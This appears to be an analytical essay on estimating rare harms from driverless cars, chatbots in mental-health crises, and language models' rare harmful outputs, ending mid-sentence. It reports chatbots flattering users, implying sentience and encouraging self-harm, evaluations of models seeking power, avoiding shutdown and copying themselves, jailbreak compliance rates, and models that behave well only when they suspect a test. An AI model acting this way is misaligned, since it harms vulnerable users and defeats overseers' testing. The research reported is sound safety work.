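Teoh and colleagues found no deaths in Waymo's crashes over 50 million miles, where they would have expected 1.1 fatal crashes at the human rate. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of no fatal crashes over that distance, so the result is only weak evidence that Waymo's fatal crash rate is lower.

At the same benchmark rate, human drivers would be expected to have about six fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles. This rate is higher than RAND's partly because it counts a fatal crash between two vehicles twice. If Waymo's cars had been in only one fatal crash over that distance, the chance of one or fewer at the human rate would be 1.8%, which most researchers would call statistically significant. One more crash would raise the chance of a record at least that good to 6%, which most would not call significant.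 Waymo itself says it has too few miles to test for a difference in deaths.

The number of serious crashes can't be reliably estimated from the number of injury crashes. Among human drivers in Waymo's benchmark, about 5.7% of injury crashes are serious or fatal. Applying that share to Waymo's 183 injury crashes predicts about ten serious or fatal crashes, but there were three. The same method would underestimate serious crashes for a car that rarely crashed but did so at full speed, and data from a few million miles with only minor collisions would not reveal the error.

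Rates per mile are also averages over everyone the fleet meets and every type of crash. Waymo's injury crashes at intersections fell by 96%, but its rear-end injury crashes fell by only 48%. Teoh and colleagues had just three Waymo crashes with cyclists, so their interval runs from 62% fewer than for human drivers to almost four times as many. Waymo's larger data set has 9 crashes with cyclists, against an expected 65. Showing a lower crash rate for cyclists took several times the mileage that the smaller study needed to show one for the fleet as a whole.

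Other companies publish little or no mileage data, so even an average crash rate can't be calculated for them. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that all driverless cars had covered about 300 million miles by the end of 2025, but they scaled up Waymo's mileage using estimates of its market share that ranged from 49% to 68%. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types between driverless and human-driven cars, which doesn't require mileage. It can therefore include every company that reports crashes, but it can't show how often the cars crash.

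### Replaying single encounters

Simulation lets researchers study fatal crashes without waiting for them to happen. Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and put Waymo's software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the driver who had to respond. Researchers can also compare the software with a sober, attentive driver in simulation, because they need only a model of how such a driver reacts, not a count of the miles such drivers travel.

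These results are impressive, but they cover only crashes that humans had, so they can show how many deaths the software might prevent but not how many it might cause. For example, a driving system that would prevent all 100 fatal crashes in a city but cause 150 of a kind that no human driver has would still score 100% on the reconstructions.

*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) covers 6.1 million miles of automated driving with trained operators behind the wheel. When an operator takes over, no one can see what the software would have done, so Waymo simulated the rest of the encounter and counted the simulated collisions along with the real ones. Waymo's car ran into the vehicle in front in only one of these collisions, after another driver had cut in and braked at once. Simulation provides more information per mile, but the results depend on a guess about what the other driver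 would have done.

The most ambitious simulators fill whole streets with road users who respond to the car and to one another, which makes them agent-based models. With *TeraSim* (2025), a simulator of this type, researchers tested the planning part of Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system. They gave it perfect information about its surroundings and ran about 6,000 episodes over 936 hours. The result was 4.16 crashes per thousand miles, which they put at about 2,000 times the human rate of 1.86 per million. (That human figure is close to the national rate of crashes, not of crashed vehicles. With the right unit the multiple would be nearer 1,300.)

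They took this as validation that the simulator could estimate crash rates, but it is weak validation because bad software and unrealistically reckless simulated traffic would both produce a high crash rate. A better test would put a simulated human driver in the same traffic and check whether it crashed about as often as real drivers do.

That test would require a lot of simulated driving. Autoware crashed every 240 miles, so a hundred crashes would take 24,000 simulated miles, compared with 54 million at the human crash rate.

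### Importance sampling and splitting

Plain simulation becomes hopeless for rare events. If a crash happens with probability $p$ in each run, the relative error of an estimate from $N$ runs is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{pN}}$$

Estimating the probability of a one-in-a-million crash with an error of 10% requires about $N$ = 100 million simulated runs. In nearly all of them, the car drives without incident.

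Importance sampling makes the dangerous conditions common and then corrects for having done so. Suppose a car hits a pedestrian only when someone steps into the road, a parked van hides them, and the road is wet. Each condition holds in 1% of encounters, independently, so all three coincide once in a million. Now run a simulation in which each condition holds half the time. One run in eight ends in a crash, but the tester counts each crash as only a small fraction of one:

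$$w = \left(\frac{0.01}{0.5}\right)^3 = 8 \times 10^{-6}$$

An eighth of $8 \times 10^{-6}$ is one in a million, which is the right answer. Reducing the error to 10% now takes about 700 runs instead of 100 million, roughly 140,000 times fewer. Real gains are usually smaller because the tester seldom knows the causes of a crash this exactly.

Splitting requires less knowledge. The tester needs only some measure of how close a run has come to disaster, and divides the path to a crash into stages. In the first stage the car comes within two seconds of a collision, in the second it has to brake as hard as it can, and in the third it hits something. Suppose that one run in a hundred passes each stage. The tester runs 30,000 ordinary encounters, saves the 300 or so that reach the first danger level, restarts the simulation 100 times from each, and repeats this at the next level. The probability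 of a crash is the product of the three shares:

$$p = \frac{1}{100} \times \frac{1}{100} \times \frac{1}{100}$$

Each share has a relative error of just under 6%, and their combined error is 10%. The total is 90,000 runs, about a thousandth of what plain simulation needs. In practice more runs are needed, because runs that restart from the same saved moment tend to end the same way.

### Where simulated encounters mislead

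Both methods reduce the error from having too few runs, but they don't correct errors in the simulator, which multiply when a crash depends on several rare conditions. If each of the three conditions in the pedestrian example holds in 2% of real encounters but 1% of simulated ones, the true crash probability is eight in a million, while the tester will report one in a million, give or take 10%. Simulated pedestrians who step out too rarely, or who always jump back before they are hit, produce this kind of mistake. Running more simulations narrows the margin of error around the wrong estimate without correcting it.

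Importance sampling can also miss causes of crashes that the tester did not think to make more common. Suppose mud on a sensor causes one additional crash per million encounters, and the tester did not increase the frequency of mud. The true rate is then two in a million, but 700 runs have less than one chance in a thousand of including the muddy case, so the estimate will almost certainly still be one in a million. Plain simulation would eventually find the muddy case if the simulator included mud.

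Some of the worst crashes involve sequences of events that few people would think to specify in advance. The crash that ended Cruise's robotaxi service began when another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which then dragged her. A simulation that stops at the first impact cannot include the dragging. A crash rate would not have given much warning either. Teoh and colleagues note that this crash and the death of a pedestrian struck by an Uber test car in 2018 were enough to shut down two companies' programmes.

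Faults shared by a whole fleet are a problem for both kinds of model. Unlike human drivers, cars running the same software will all make the same mistake in the same situation. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) cites a Reuters report that Waymo recalled 1,200 cars in May 2025 after minor collisions. In May 2026 Waymo paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to improve how its cars handled construction sites, although NHTSA's data showed no such incident in Phoenix. Simulating one car in one encounter may well expose such a fault, but it will not show how many cars would meet the same situation on the same day.

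The Poisson model fails here because it treats every mile as a separate trial. Waymo's totals also combine miles driven on successive software releases, most of which no longer run on any car. For a fault introduced by an update, the number of trials is closer to the number of updates. If a company had issued 50 updates without a fleet-wide disaster, the risk from the next one could still be as high as 6% by the rule of three, however many miles its cars had driven.

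## Chatbot users in mental-health crises

People tell chatbots about suicidal thoughts, delusions and loneliness, and some have died or fallen seriously ill after months of such conversations. Chatbot companies have a log of every conversation, the equivalent of Waymo's mileage record. Outsiders see only the percentages that companies choose to publish and the logs that users or their families choose to share. Researchers have used the percentages to build aggregate models and have also built agent-level models of single users, but the two kinds of model share almost no data.

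### OpenAI's weekly percentages

The most widely used figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimates that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users in a given week show possible signs of a mental-health emergency related to psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* gives ChatGPT's weekly users at the time as 800 million, so the percentages correspond to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people, some of whom are in both groups.

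To make the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to the signs of each condition, had outside clinicians review its definitions, and ran a detection system on real conversations. Such a system makes two kinds of error, and for rare conditions the false alarms matter a great deal. The share of users it flags is

$$\text{flagged share} = s\,p + f\,(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the true share in crisis, $s$ the fraction of them that the system catches and $f$ the fraction of other users that it flags by mistake. Suppose it catches 80% of true cases. If it never raises a false alarm, a flagged share of 0.15% means that 0.19% of users are in crisis. If it wrongly flags one user in 1,000, the true share is only 0.06%, and two out of three flagged users are false alarms. OpenAI explained this trade-off but published neither $s$ nor $f$, and warned that its estimates might change materially.

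The weekly figure also doesn't determine how many people are in crisis over a year. The yearly share is 0.15% if the same users are in crisis every week, and 7.8% (52 × 0.15%) if different users are in crisis each week. With 900 million users, that is 1.35 million people in a lasting crisis or about 70 million in a brief one. A typical user's risk differs between these cases even though the weekly total is the same.

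The percentages are old, but in August 2026 NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) still applied the 0.15% from October 2025 to the current number of users. Newer results from OpenAI, described in Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, measure how its models respond. In long simulated conversations about self-harm, recent models followed OpenAI's policies in about 99% of responses, compared with 86% for an earlier model. Steven Adler, a former safety lead at OpenAI, has cautioned that AI companies are more inclined to publish analyses that reflect well on them, as Raicu notes.

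### From 0.60 to 0.33 failures per conversation

Mengesha and colleagues used the 0.15% figure to estimate the trend in the number of conversations in which American users seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the chatbot encourages those thoughts or fails to discourage them.

They started with ChatGPT's weekly users, counted 18% of them as American, and divided by ChatGPT's share of visits to chatbot websites to include users of other chatbots. This gave 34 million American chatbot users a week in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. They assumed that 0.15% of these users had an at-risk conversation each week. They took the share of failed responses from OpenAI's test results for ChatGPT's default model at the time. That share was 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, after the release of GPT-5, and 8% from October, after an update.

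| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations at risk | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times as many |
| Failed responses | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times as many |
| Failures per conversation at risk | 0.60 | 0.33 | down 44% |

The label for this pattern is "Mitigating", which means that exposure is rising while harm per unit of exposure is not. If both were rising, the label would be "Escalating". To allow for error, Mengesha and colleagues let the yearly totals vary at random, with 95% ranges of a factor of 2 either way for failures and 1.5 for conversations at risk. The result was Mitigating with a weight of 58.6%, Unclassifiable with 31.6% and Escalating with 9.8%. Those ranges alone would favour a falling rate more strongly, at about 82%. But neither percentage is the probability that chatbots really became safer, because both take the assumptions behind the totals for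 granted:

1. The share of users in crisis was 0.15% in both years. OpenAI published one estimate, in October 2025. The threefold rise in exposure is therefore just the growth in users, and would miss any change in how readily people confide in chatbots.
2. All platforms resemble ChatGPT, both in who uses them and in how they respond. Google had published no comparable figure for Gemini, the second-largest chatbot, by May 2026. ChatGPT's share of users was also falling, so an error here distorts 2025 more than 2024.
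3. Users of all ages are alike. They probably aren't. A survey described by Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health*, found that 13.1% of people aged 13 to 21 asked AI for mental-health advice, but 22.2% of those aged 18 to 21 did.
4. Americans are as likely to be in crisis as ChatGPT's users worldwide, and each user in crisis has one such conversation a week.
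5. Chatbots fail as often in real conversations as in OpenAI's tests. OpenAI says otherwise: it picked test cases that were likely to produce bad responses, and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic.

The use of test results affects the trend most. Mengesha and colleagues calculated failures by multiplying conversations by a failure share, so dividing failures by conversations only returns that share. The fall from 0.60 to 0.33 therefore comes from OpenAI's test results, weighted by the number of users in each month.

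The trend can still be informative if the tests exaggerate failures by the same factor throughout, because the factor then cancels. There is some support for this between August and October 2025, when the assumed failure share fell by 60%, close to the 65% fall that OpenAI estimated for real traffic. The effect of the earlier switch from GPT-4o, the previous default model, is less certain. Clinicians who rated responses to difficult conversations found 52% fewer undesired answers from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, while the trend study's inputs imply 87% fewer. Applying the clinicians' figure from August onward gives a 2025 rate of about 0.43. Failures per conversation therefore probably fell, but perhaps by much less than 44%.

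A failed response also does not necessarily lead to an injury. After removing duplicates and general articles from the OECD's records, Mengesha and colleagues found one case of suicide in 2024 and three cases of suicide, murder-suicide or self-harm in 2025. News reports miss many cases, and no one knows how many injuries the four million failed responses caused.

### A worsening group inside an improving average

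Most of the prominent suicide cases in which families blame a chatbot involve teenagers. Many teenagers use companion apps such as Character.AI, whose characters tend to agree with users and which had 45 million monthly users in 2025. Suppose, purely for illustration, that teenagers on these apps account for 5% of conversations at risk and that the apps become worse at handling them:

| | Conversations, 2024 | Failure rate, 2024 | Conversations, 2025 | Failure rate, 2025 |
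|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teenagers on companion apps | 0.2 million | 60% | 0.6 million | 90% |
| Everyone else | 3.8 million | 60% | 11.4 million | 30% |
| All users | 4 million | 60% | 12 million | 33% |

The bottom row matches the published trend and would still be labelled "Mitigating", even though failures in the teenage group have risen from 120,000 to 540,000. The published average could also arise if a third of all at-risk conversations failed every time and the rest never failed. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their averages may hide such differences and suggest analysing teenagers and companion apps separately, which would require companies to publish the data.

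Yearly averages can also hide a bad week. Hundreds of millions of people use the same default model, so a faulty update is a common shock that affects them all at once. At the December 2025 level of use, there are about 365,000 at-risk conversations in the United States each week. If the failure rate on every platform rose from 8% back to 60% for one week, about 219,000 responses would fail instead of 29,000. The extra 190,000 would add less than 5% to the year's total of four million, so the label would probably not change.

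### A rational user and a flattering chatbot

These totals don't describe what happens to a person during the conversation. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates one user at a time to study delusional spirals, in which a user grows ever more confident of a false belief over a long conversation. Many people blame these spirals on sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with whatever the user says.

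The simulated user wants to know the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe, and starts out undecided. In each round she states an opinion, picking each answer with the probability she currently gives it. The chatbot draws two facts, each of which points to the right answer with probability 3/5 and to the wrong one with probability 2/5. With probability $\pi$, the sycophancy parameter, it then makes whatever claim best supports the opinion she just stated, inventing it if necessary. Otherwise it reports one of the two facts at random.

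The user believes that the chatbot is impartial and updates by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. Each misleading reply multiplies her odds on the falsehood by

$$\frac{3/5}{2/5} = 1.5$$

and each accurate reply divides them by 1.5. She reaches 99% confidence in the falsehood, or odds of 99 to 1, once she has received 12 more misleading replies than accurate ones, since $1.5^{12} \approx 130$.

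With an impartial chatbot this almost never happens, because accurate replies outnumber misleading ones. Sycophancy adds feedback. If the user gives the falsehood a probability of $b$, the chance that the next reply is misleading is

$$\pi b + (1-\pi)\,\frac{2}{5}$$

For $\pi = 0.5$, this exceeds one half when $b$ is above 0.6. A single misleading reply raises an undecided user's $b$ to exactly 0.6, and after a second one in a row, further misleading replies are more likely than accurate ones. The same feedback can also move a user towards the truth, so users who start with identical beliefs end up with very different ones.

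Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each value of $\pi$ from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1, and measured the share in which the user at some point became 99% sure of the falsehood. The share was close to zero for the impartial chatbot, significantly higher at $\pi = 0.1$, and one half at $\pi = 1$, where the replies contain no information about the truth. Solving the equations above gives about 31% for $\pi = 0.5$, which is at the low end of the 50% to 70% that an earlier study measured in leading models.

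They also tested two remedies. The first was a chatbot that may choose among true facts but not invent any. It misled fewer users, but still some, because at least one of the two facts points the wrong way 64% of the time ($1 - 0.6^2$). The second was a user who knows that the chatbot may be flattering her and estimates how much. She did better too, but remained at greater risk than with an impartial chatbot when $\pi$ was between 0.1 and 0.5. At higher values the flattery became easy to detect. Selective truths misled her more than inventions did, presumably because they are harder to recognise as flattery.

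Real people can hold firm beliefs, ask a friend or close the app. The model by Chandra and colleagues therefore doesn't show that its rational user is an upper limit on how well real people could resist, although Chandra and colleagues regard it as one.

 

A user's starting belief alone greatly changes the risk. At $\pi = 0.5$, a user who begins 90% sure of the truth has about a 0.3% chance of ending up 99% sure of the falsehood, a hundredth of the undecided user's risk. The share of a real population that would spiral therefore depends on how many people start out undecided, which the simulation includes no data on.

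The simulation shows that sycophancy can mislead someone who reasons well, but it is not a clinical model of how people become psychotic. The simulated user has no illness, mood, sleep or social life. She would also change her mind if she received enough accurate replies, whereas psychiatrists define a delusion as a belief that stays fixed despite conflicting evidence.

### Chat logs from 19 users

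*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis et al., 2026) analyzes the chat logs of 19 people, many of them from a support group, who reported psychological harm from chatbots. The logs contain 391,562 messages, and most of those with a known model were exchanged with GPT-4o. The researchers defined 28 kinds of message and used a language model to label each message. Its labels matched the human majority on 77.9% of a test sample.

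More than 70% of the chatbots' messages contained sycophancy, and 21.2% implied that the chatbot was sentient. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. After either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long. Romance may keep people talking, or the most attached users may both talk longest and express romantic interest.

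The researchers checked by hand every message that the language model had labelled as suicidal and confirmed 69. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or referred the user to outside help in response to 56.4% of these, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in response to 9.9%. The first figure implies a failure rate of about 44%, lower than the 60% that Mengesha and colleagues assumed in the trend study for ordinary users in the same period, even though these logs come from people who had been harmed. The comparison is rough, because the sample is small and a chatbot has several chances to fail in a conversation with several such messages. Still, it suggests that 60% was too high for average traffic.

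The study includes only users for whom something went wrong, so the logs can't be used to estimate how common such spirals are or, on their own, to identify risk factors. For example, all 19 users treated the chatbot as if it were a person, but without logs from similar users who came to no harm, no one can tell whether that is a warning sign or just typical of heavy users.

### Who influences whom

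A sceptic could accept everything in the logs and still argue that the users were already becoming delusional and the chatbots merely echoed them. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, tested this with a statistical model fitted to logs from 19 users. For each message, the model predicts the probability $P$ that it endorses a delusion:

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \alpha + \beta_{\text{self}}\,z_{\text{self}} + \beta_{\text{other}}\,z_{\text{other}}$$

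Here $z_{\text{self}}$ is the remaining influence of the writer's own earlier delusional messages and $z_{\text{other}}$ that of the other party's. Every delusional message adds to these quantities, and its influence then decays exponentially. The $\beta$ coefficients measure how strongly the influence acts. With two writers, there are four paths of influence:

| Path | Strength ($\beta$) | Half-life, in turns | Average contribution to log-odds |
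|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User to own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot to own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

Users had a strong effect on the chatbot's next reply, but this effect faded almost at once. The chatbot's influence on itself was the largest on average, and a contribution of 1.09 roughly triples the odds of a delusional message. Once a chatbot had endorsed a delusion, it tended to keep doing so. Chandra and colleagues' simulation leaves out this self-influence because its chatbot responds only to the user's latest opinion. A less sycophantic chatbot might therefore still sustain a delusion it had already endorsed.

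When Mehta and colleagues removed the path from chatbot to user, the model fitted much worse ($\chi^2 = 2988$ with 3 degrees of freedom). This counts against the view that chatbots merely echo their users, but it shows only that a chatbot's delusional messages help to predict the user's later ones, not that they cause them. A third factor, such as a manic episode that intensifies over several days, could drive both. The language model that labelled the messages also read each one together with the three before it, so a delusional reply from the chatbot may have made the user's next message look more delusional than it was. An experiment that tried to make people delusional would settle the question but would be unethical.

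### Newer models in old conversations

Most of the logs come from models that have since been replaced. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) gave newer models 589 excerpts from the conversations of 18 of these users and scored their replies for 16 kinds of behaviour. The original chatbots showed delusional behaviour in 86.2% of the scored replies, compared with 15.6% for GPT-5.4, released in 2026.

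That comparison overstates the new model's improvement, because the researchers had picked excerpts in which the original chatbot behaved badly. When they ran GPT-4o again on the same excerpts, its rate was 50.3%. The fairer comparison, 50.3% against 15.6%, still shows a large improvement. The share of replies that facilitated harm fell from 6.7% to less than 1%. This evidence from outside OpenAI supports the direction of the trend in failures per conversation, although newer or larger models were not better on every measure.

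Chatbots failed to discourage self-harm more often in longer conversations. When Moore and colleagues put 350 additional earlier messages before the excerpt, the failure rate rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Both rates are far above the 8% that the trend study assumed for late 2025. They come from deliberately selected conversations, so they are weak evidence about the average user, but they show that an average can be a poor guide to the risk for someone who has been talking to a chatbot for weeks.

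The excerpts are fixed, so what the user writes next doesn't depend on the model's reply, whereas simulated users can react to it. Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between users in crisis and 77 versions of AI models released between May 2024 and July 2026. Newer models responded much better to obvious crises but sometimes still responded poorly to role-play and creative writing about suicide. OpenAI and Anthropic gave Transluce anonymised information about how real people seek mental-health support from their chatbots, which made the simulated users more realistic. This is a modest example of population data informing an agent-level model.

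### Linking conversations to outcomes

Neither the percentages nor the logs can show whether a chatbot caused a particular death. NPR describes a 29-year-old woman who died by suicide in February 2025 after confiding in ChatGPT for months. Her parents and her therapist had not known that she was suicidal. The log records what she told no one else, but it can't show what would have happened if she had never used a chatbot. More than a million users a week show signs of suicidal planning, so some would die even if chatbots had no effect or a protective one. Chatbots could also reduce total deaths while contributing to some. If they prevented 300 deaths and contributed to 100 that would not otherwise have happened, the total would fall by 200.

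Clinical records help to identify who is vulnerable. Dolan (2026) reports in *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real* that 61% of "AI psychosis" cases at one large medical centre involved patients in their first episode of psychosis. Whether this means first-episode patients were at higher risk depends on their share of all the centre's psychosis patients who used chatbots. If that share was also 61%, their risk was the same as other patients'. If it was only 30%, they were more than three times as likely as other patients to be a case.

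The missing data would link each person's conversations, including which model they used and for how long, to their age, their medical history and what happened to them afterwards. The sample would need to include users who came to no harm. A random sample would need about 67,000 weekly users to include 100 with explicit signs of suicidal planning, and far more to include many hospital admissions. It would be cheaper to start from hospital cases and compare each with several similar chatbot users who were not admitted. Moore and colleagues also want companies to share borderline cases with independent researchers, because such cases could reveal early warning signs.

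Comparing cases with other users would still leave doubt about whether chatbots cause crises, since people who are becoming ill may use chatbots more. A company could reduce that doubt by giving a safety update to a randomly chosen half of its users a few weeks early and comparing outcomes between the two groups. Suppose that 10 in every million users have a severe crisis during those weeks and the update prevents a tenth of these crises. With a million users in each group, the expected numbers would be 10 crises without the update and 9 with it, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. With 100 million in each group, they would be 1,000 and 900, a difference of a little over two standard errors. Only the largest chatbot companies have that many users, and they would need a lawful and private way to learn which users had been admitted to hospital.

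## Predicting rare harmful outputs before deployment

Crash reports and chat logs exist only once people have used a system. Before a release, a developer has perhaps a few thousand test queries and wants to know what will happen over billions of real ones. A test that small will usually produce no examples of a rare failure. If 3,000 queries produce no harmful outputs, the rule of three implies only that the rate is probably below one in 1,000, which would still allow a million harmful outputs in a billion queries.

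Researchers have tried to learn more from each test query by measuring how close the model comes to failing on it. They then scale these measurements up to a whole deployment. The result is an agent-level model that uses queries instead of people as the individuals.

### Failure probabilities of single queries

A language model picks its words partly at random, so it may refuse a request 9,999 times and comply once. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five small open models. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when they took only its most likely answer to each. When they drew 10,000 answers to each request, it complied at least once with 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, which complied least, the shares were 0.3% and 17.9%.

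Each query therefore has its own probability of producing a harmful output, which Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call its elicitation probability. If every query had the same probability $p$, the chance of at least one harmful output in $n$ queries would be

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

For a probability of one in a million and a million queries, that is 63%. When the probabilities differ, the chance becomes

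$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

If the queries are independent random draws, putting the true average into the first formula still gives the right answer. But testers don't know the true average, and it doesn't show how the risk is distributed across queries. Suppose model A has a one-in-a-million chance of failing on every query, while model B fails 1% of the time on one query in 10,000 and never on the others. Both average one in a million, and both have a 63% chance of at least one failure in a million queries. Yet 90% of test sets with 1,000 queries contain none of B's dangerous ones, so a tester who perfectly measured the failure probability of every query in the set would usually conclude that B never fails. B is also much easier to abuse. Someone who finds a dangerous query and repeats it 100 times has a 63% chance of getting a harmful output, compared with 0.01% for 100 queries to A.

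### Extrapolating to the worst query

Jones and colleagues used extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, to forecast the highest elicitation probability among far more queries than they had tested. Engineers use the same theory to estimate the height of a hundred-year flood from a few decades of river levels. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many independent draws tends towards one of three families of distribution. Jones and colleagues assumed the Gumbel family, whose tail thins out exponentially.

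Their method has three steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability $p$ of each test query and convert it to a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$. The score rises with $p$ and spreads out the tiny probabilities.
2. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, $\log S(\psi) = a\psi + b$, where $S(\psi)$ is the share of queries that score above $\psi$.
3. Find the score that one query in $n$ exceeds by setting $S = 1/n$, and convert it back to a probability:

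$$Q_\psi(n) = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}, \qquad Q_p(n) = e^{-e^{-Q_\psi(n)}}$$

(The paper prints $b$ with the wrong sign in this formula.) $Q_p(n)$ is the forecast for the worst of $n$ queries.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one in 100 has an elicitation probability above $10^{-6}$ and one in 1,000 has one above $10^{-4}$. Straight-line extrapolation multiplies the exponent by the same factor, here 4/6, for every tenfold increase in the number of queries. The exponent is then −2.67 for 10,000 queries and −1.78 for 100,000. A developer who saw nothing worse than one in 10,000 in testing would therefore expect the worst of 100,000 queries to elicit the harmful output about 1.7% of the time. The forecast is sensitive to the test data. If the second measurement had been $3 \times 10^{-5}$, about a third as high, the forecast would have been 0.27%, about a sixth as high.

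To test the method on misuse, Jones and colleagues had a model write up to 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, then measured how likely Claude models from 2024 were to give the dangerous information. To test it on misaligned actions, they gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 100,000 different sets of background instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere.

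They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 queries. For the highest elicitation probability, they compared the forecasts with results for 10,000 to 90,000 queries, an extrapolation of up to 900-fold. For the chance of at least one harmful output, they tested forecasts for up to 500,000 queries, simulated by drawing repeatedly from the queries they had. As a baseline, they fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. The table gives typical errors for misuse as factors, converted from average errors on a logarithmic scale.

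| Forecast | Extreme value method | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | about 50 | about 240 |
| Share of queries above a danger threshold | about 6 | about 4,500 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output | about 20 | about 330 |

The typical error was a factor of 50, but 72% of the forecasts in the first row were within a factor of ten, so a minority of very bad forecasts must account for much of the average. In extrapolations from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten. The method also tended to err on the safe side, with only 34% of its forecasts too low, compared with 72% for the bell curve. For misaligned actions, forecasts of the highest probability were typically off by only about 15%. This result is less impressive because each question had two options and the highest probabilities were presumably already large.

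The main misuse results concern the probability of one fixed sentence, which researchers can calculate without generating answers, but real answers can give the same information in many ways. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each of 10,000 queries and searched them for a keyword indicating that information. For sets of queries where no elicitation probability exceeded 50% in the test but at least one did in the simulated deployment, the method predicted this 75% of the time.

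### Rare kinds of query

All the misuse queries on a topic came from the same generator, so they resembled one another more than real users' queries do. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the forecast on real user prompts that a public dataset marks as toxic, and measured the probability that a reply begins with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest probability was too low for all eleven models. In one example, chosen because the error was large, they extrapolated only eightfold, from 250 prompts to 2,050, and the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60.

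Their analysis helps explain why the method errs in opposite directions in the two studies. Chance variation in the top ten scores pushes the forecast up on average. But the forecast will be too low if the tail is heavier than the straight line implies, or if real use includes a dangerous kind of query that is too rare to appear in the test. Model B is an extreme case of the second problem, because a line fitted to 1,000 harmless queries contains no information about the one in 10,000 that is harmful. A forecast that is too low is the more worrying error for a developer, and it occurred on the more realistic data.

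Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecast. They fine-tuned models so that the highest scores in a small test set would predict those in a larger one. In a game where the model must keep a password secret, this cut the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60. A gentler version of the training, used on the toxic prompts, cut it by a factor of 3.2. These results are promising, but the largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters. They also warn that a model may learn to score well without becoming safer, for instance by misbehaving later in its reply.

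### Cheaper estimates and 7,725 queries

The extrapolation needs an elicitation probability for every test query, and measuring one by brute force is expensive. For a probability of one in 10,000, 500 answers have only a 5% chance of including a harmful one. Angell and colleagues used importance sampling, the method that driving researchers use to make dangerous conditions common in simulation. They built an altered copy of each model that gives harmful answers more often, drew answers from the copy, and corrected for the alteration:

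$$\hat p = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{P_{\text{original}}(x_i)}{P_{\text{altered}}(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is one of $k$ sampled answers, each $P$ is the probability that a model gives exactly that answer, and $h(x_i)$ is 1 if a separate judging model calls it harmful and 0 otherwise.

The estimates matched brute-force results with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The brute-force results came from 10,000 answers per query, so they can't confirm estimates of much smaller probabilities, some of which are as low as five in a trillion. The method also requires access to the model's internal workings, which outsiders don't have for the leading commercial models.

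Angell and colleagues then tested whether such estimates predict the risk from new queries. They had another model reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, which gave 7,725 queries, and split these at random into 30% for evaluation and 70% to stand in for deployment. If $F(\tau)$ is the share of evaluation queries with an elicitation probability of at most $\tau$, the chance that at least one of $n$ new queries exceeds $\tau$ is

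$$1 - F(\tau)^n$$

For example, if one evaluation query in 1,000 exceeds the threshold, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 new queries will exceed it. The predictions were close to the results in the deployment set at several thresholds.

This was an easier test than forecasting a real deployment. A random split almost certainly puts rewordings of every request in both sets, so the deployment set contained only new wordings of requests already in the evaluation set. Those wordings still made prediction difficult, because harmless-looking changes often shifted the probability by several orders of magnitude. The deployment set was also only 2.3 times as large as the evaluation set, and the formula uses the observed distribution without extrapolating its tail. If no evaluation query exceeds a threshold, the predicted chance of exceeding it is zero, even for a trillion queries.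 The natural next step, which Angell and colleagues suggest, is to use their less compute-intensive estimates as inputs to the extrapolation by Jones and colleagues.

### Estimating risk without a failing input

Suppose a model behaves well whenever it suspects a test and misbehaves only when it sees a real opportunity to cause harm. Testers might then never find an input on which it fails. In Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research organisation, proposes to estimate the probability of failure from the structure of the network instead. The quantity it wants is

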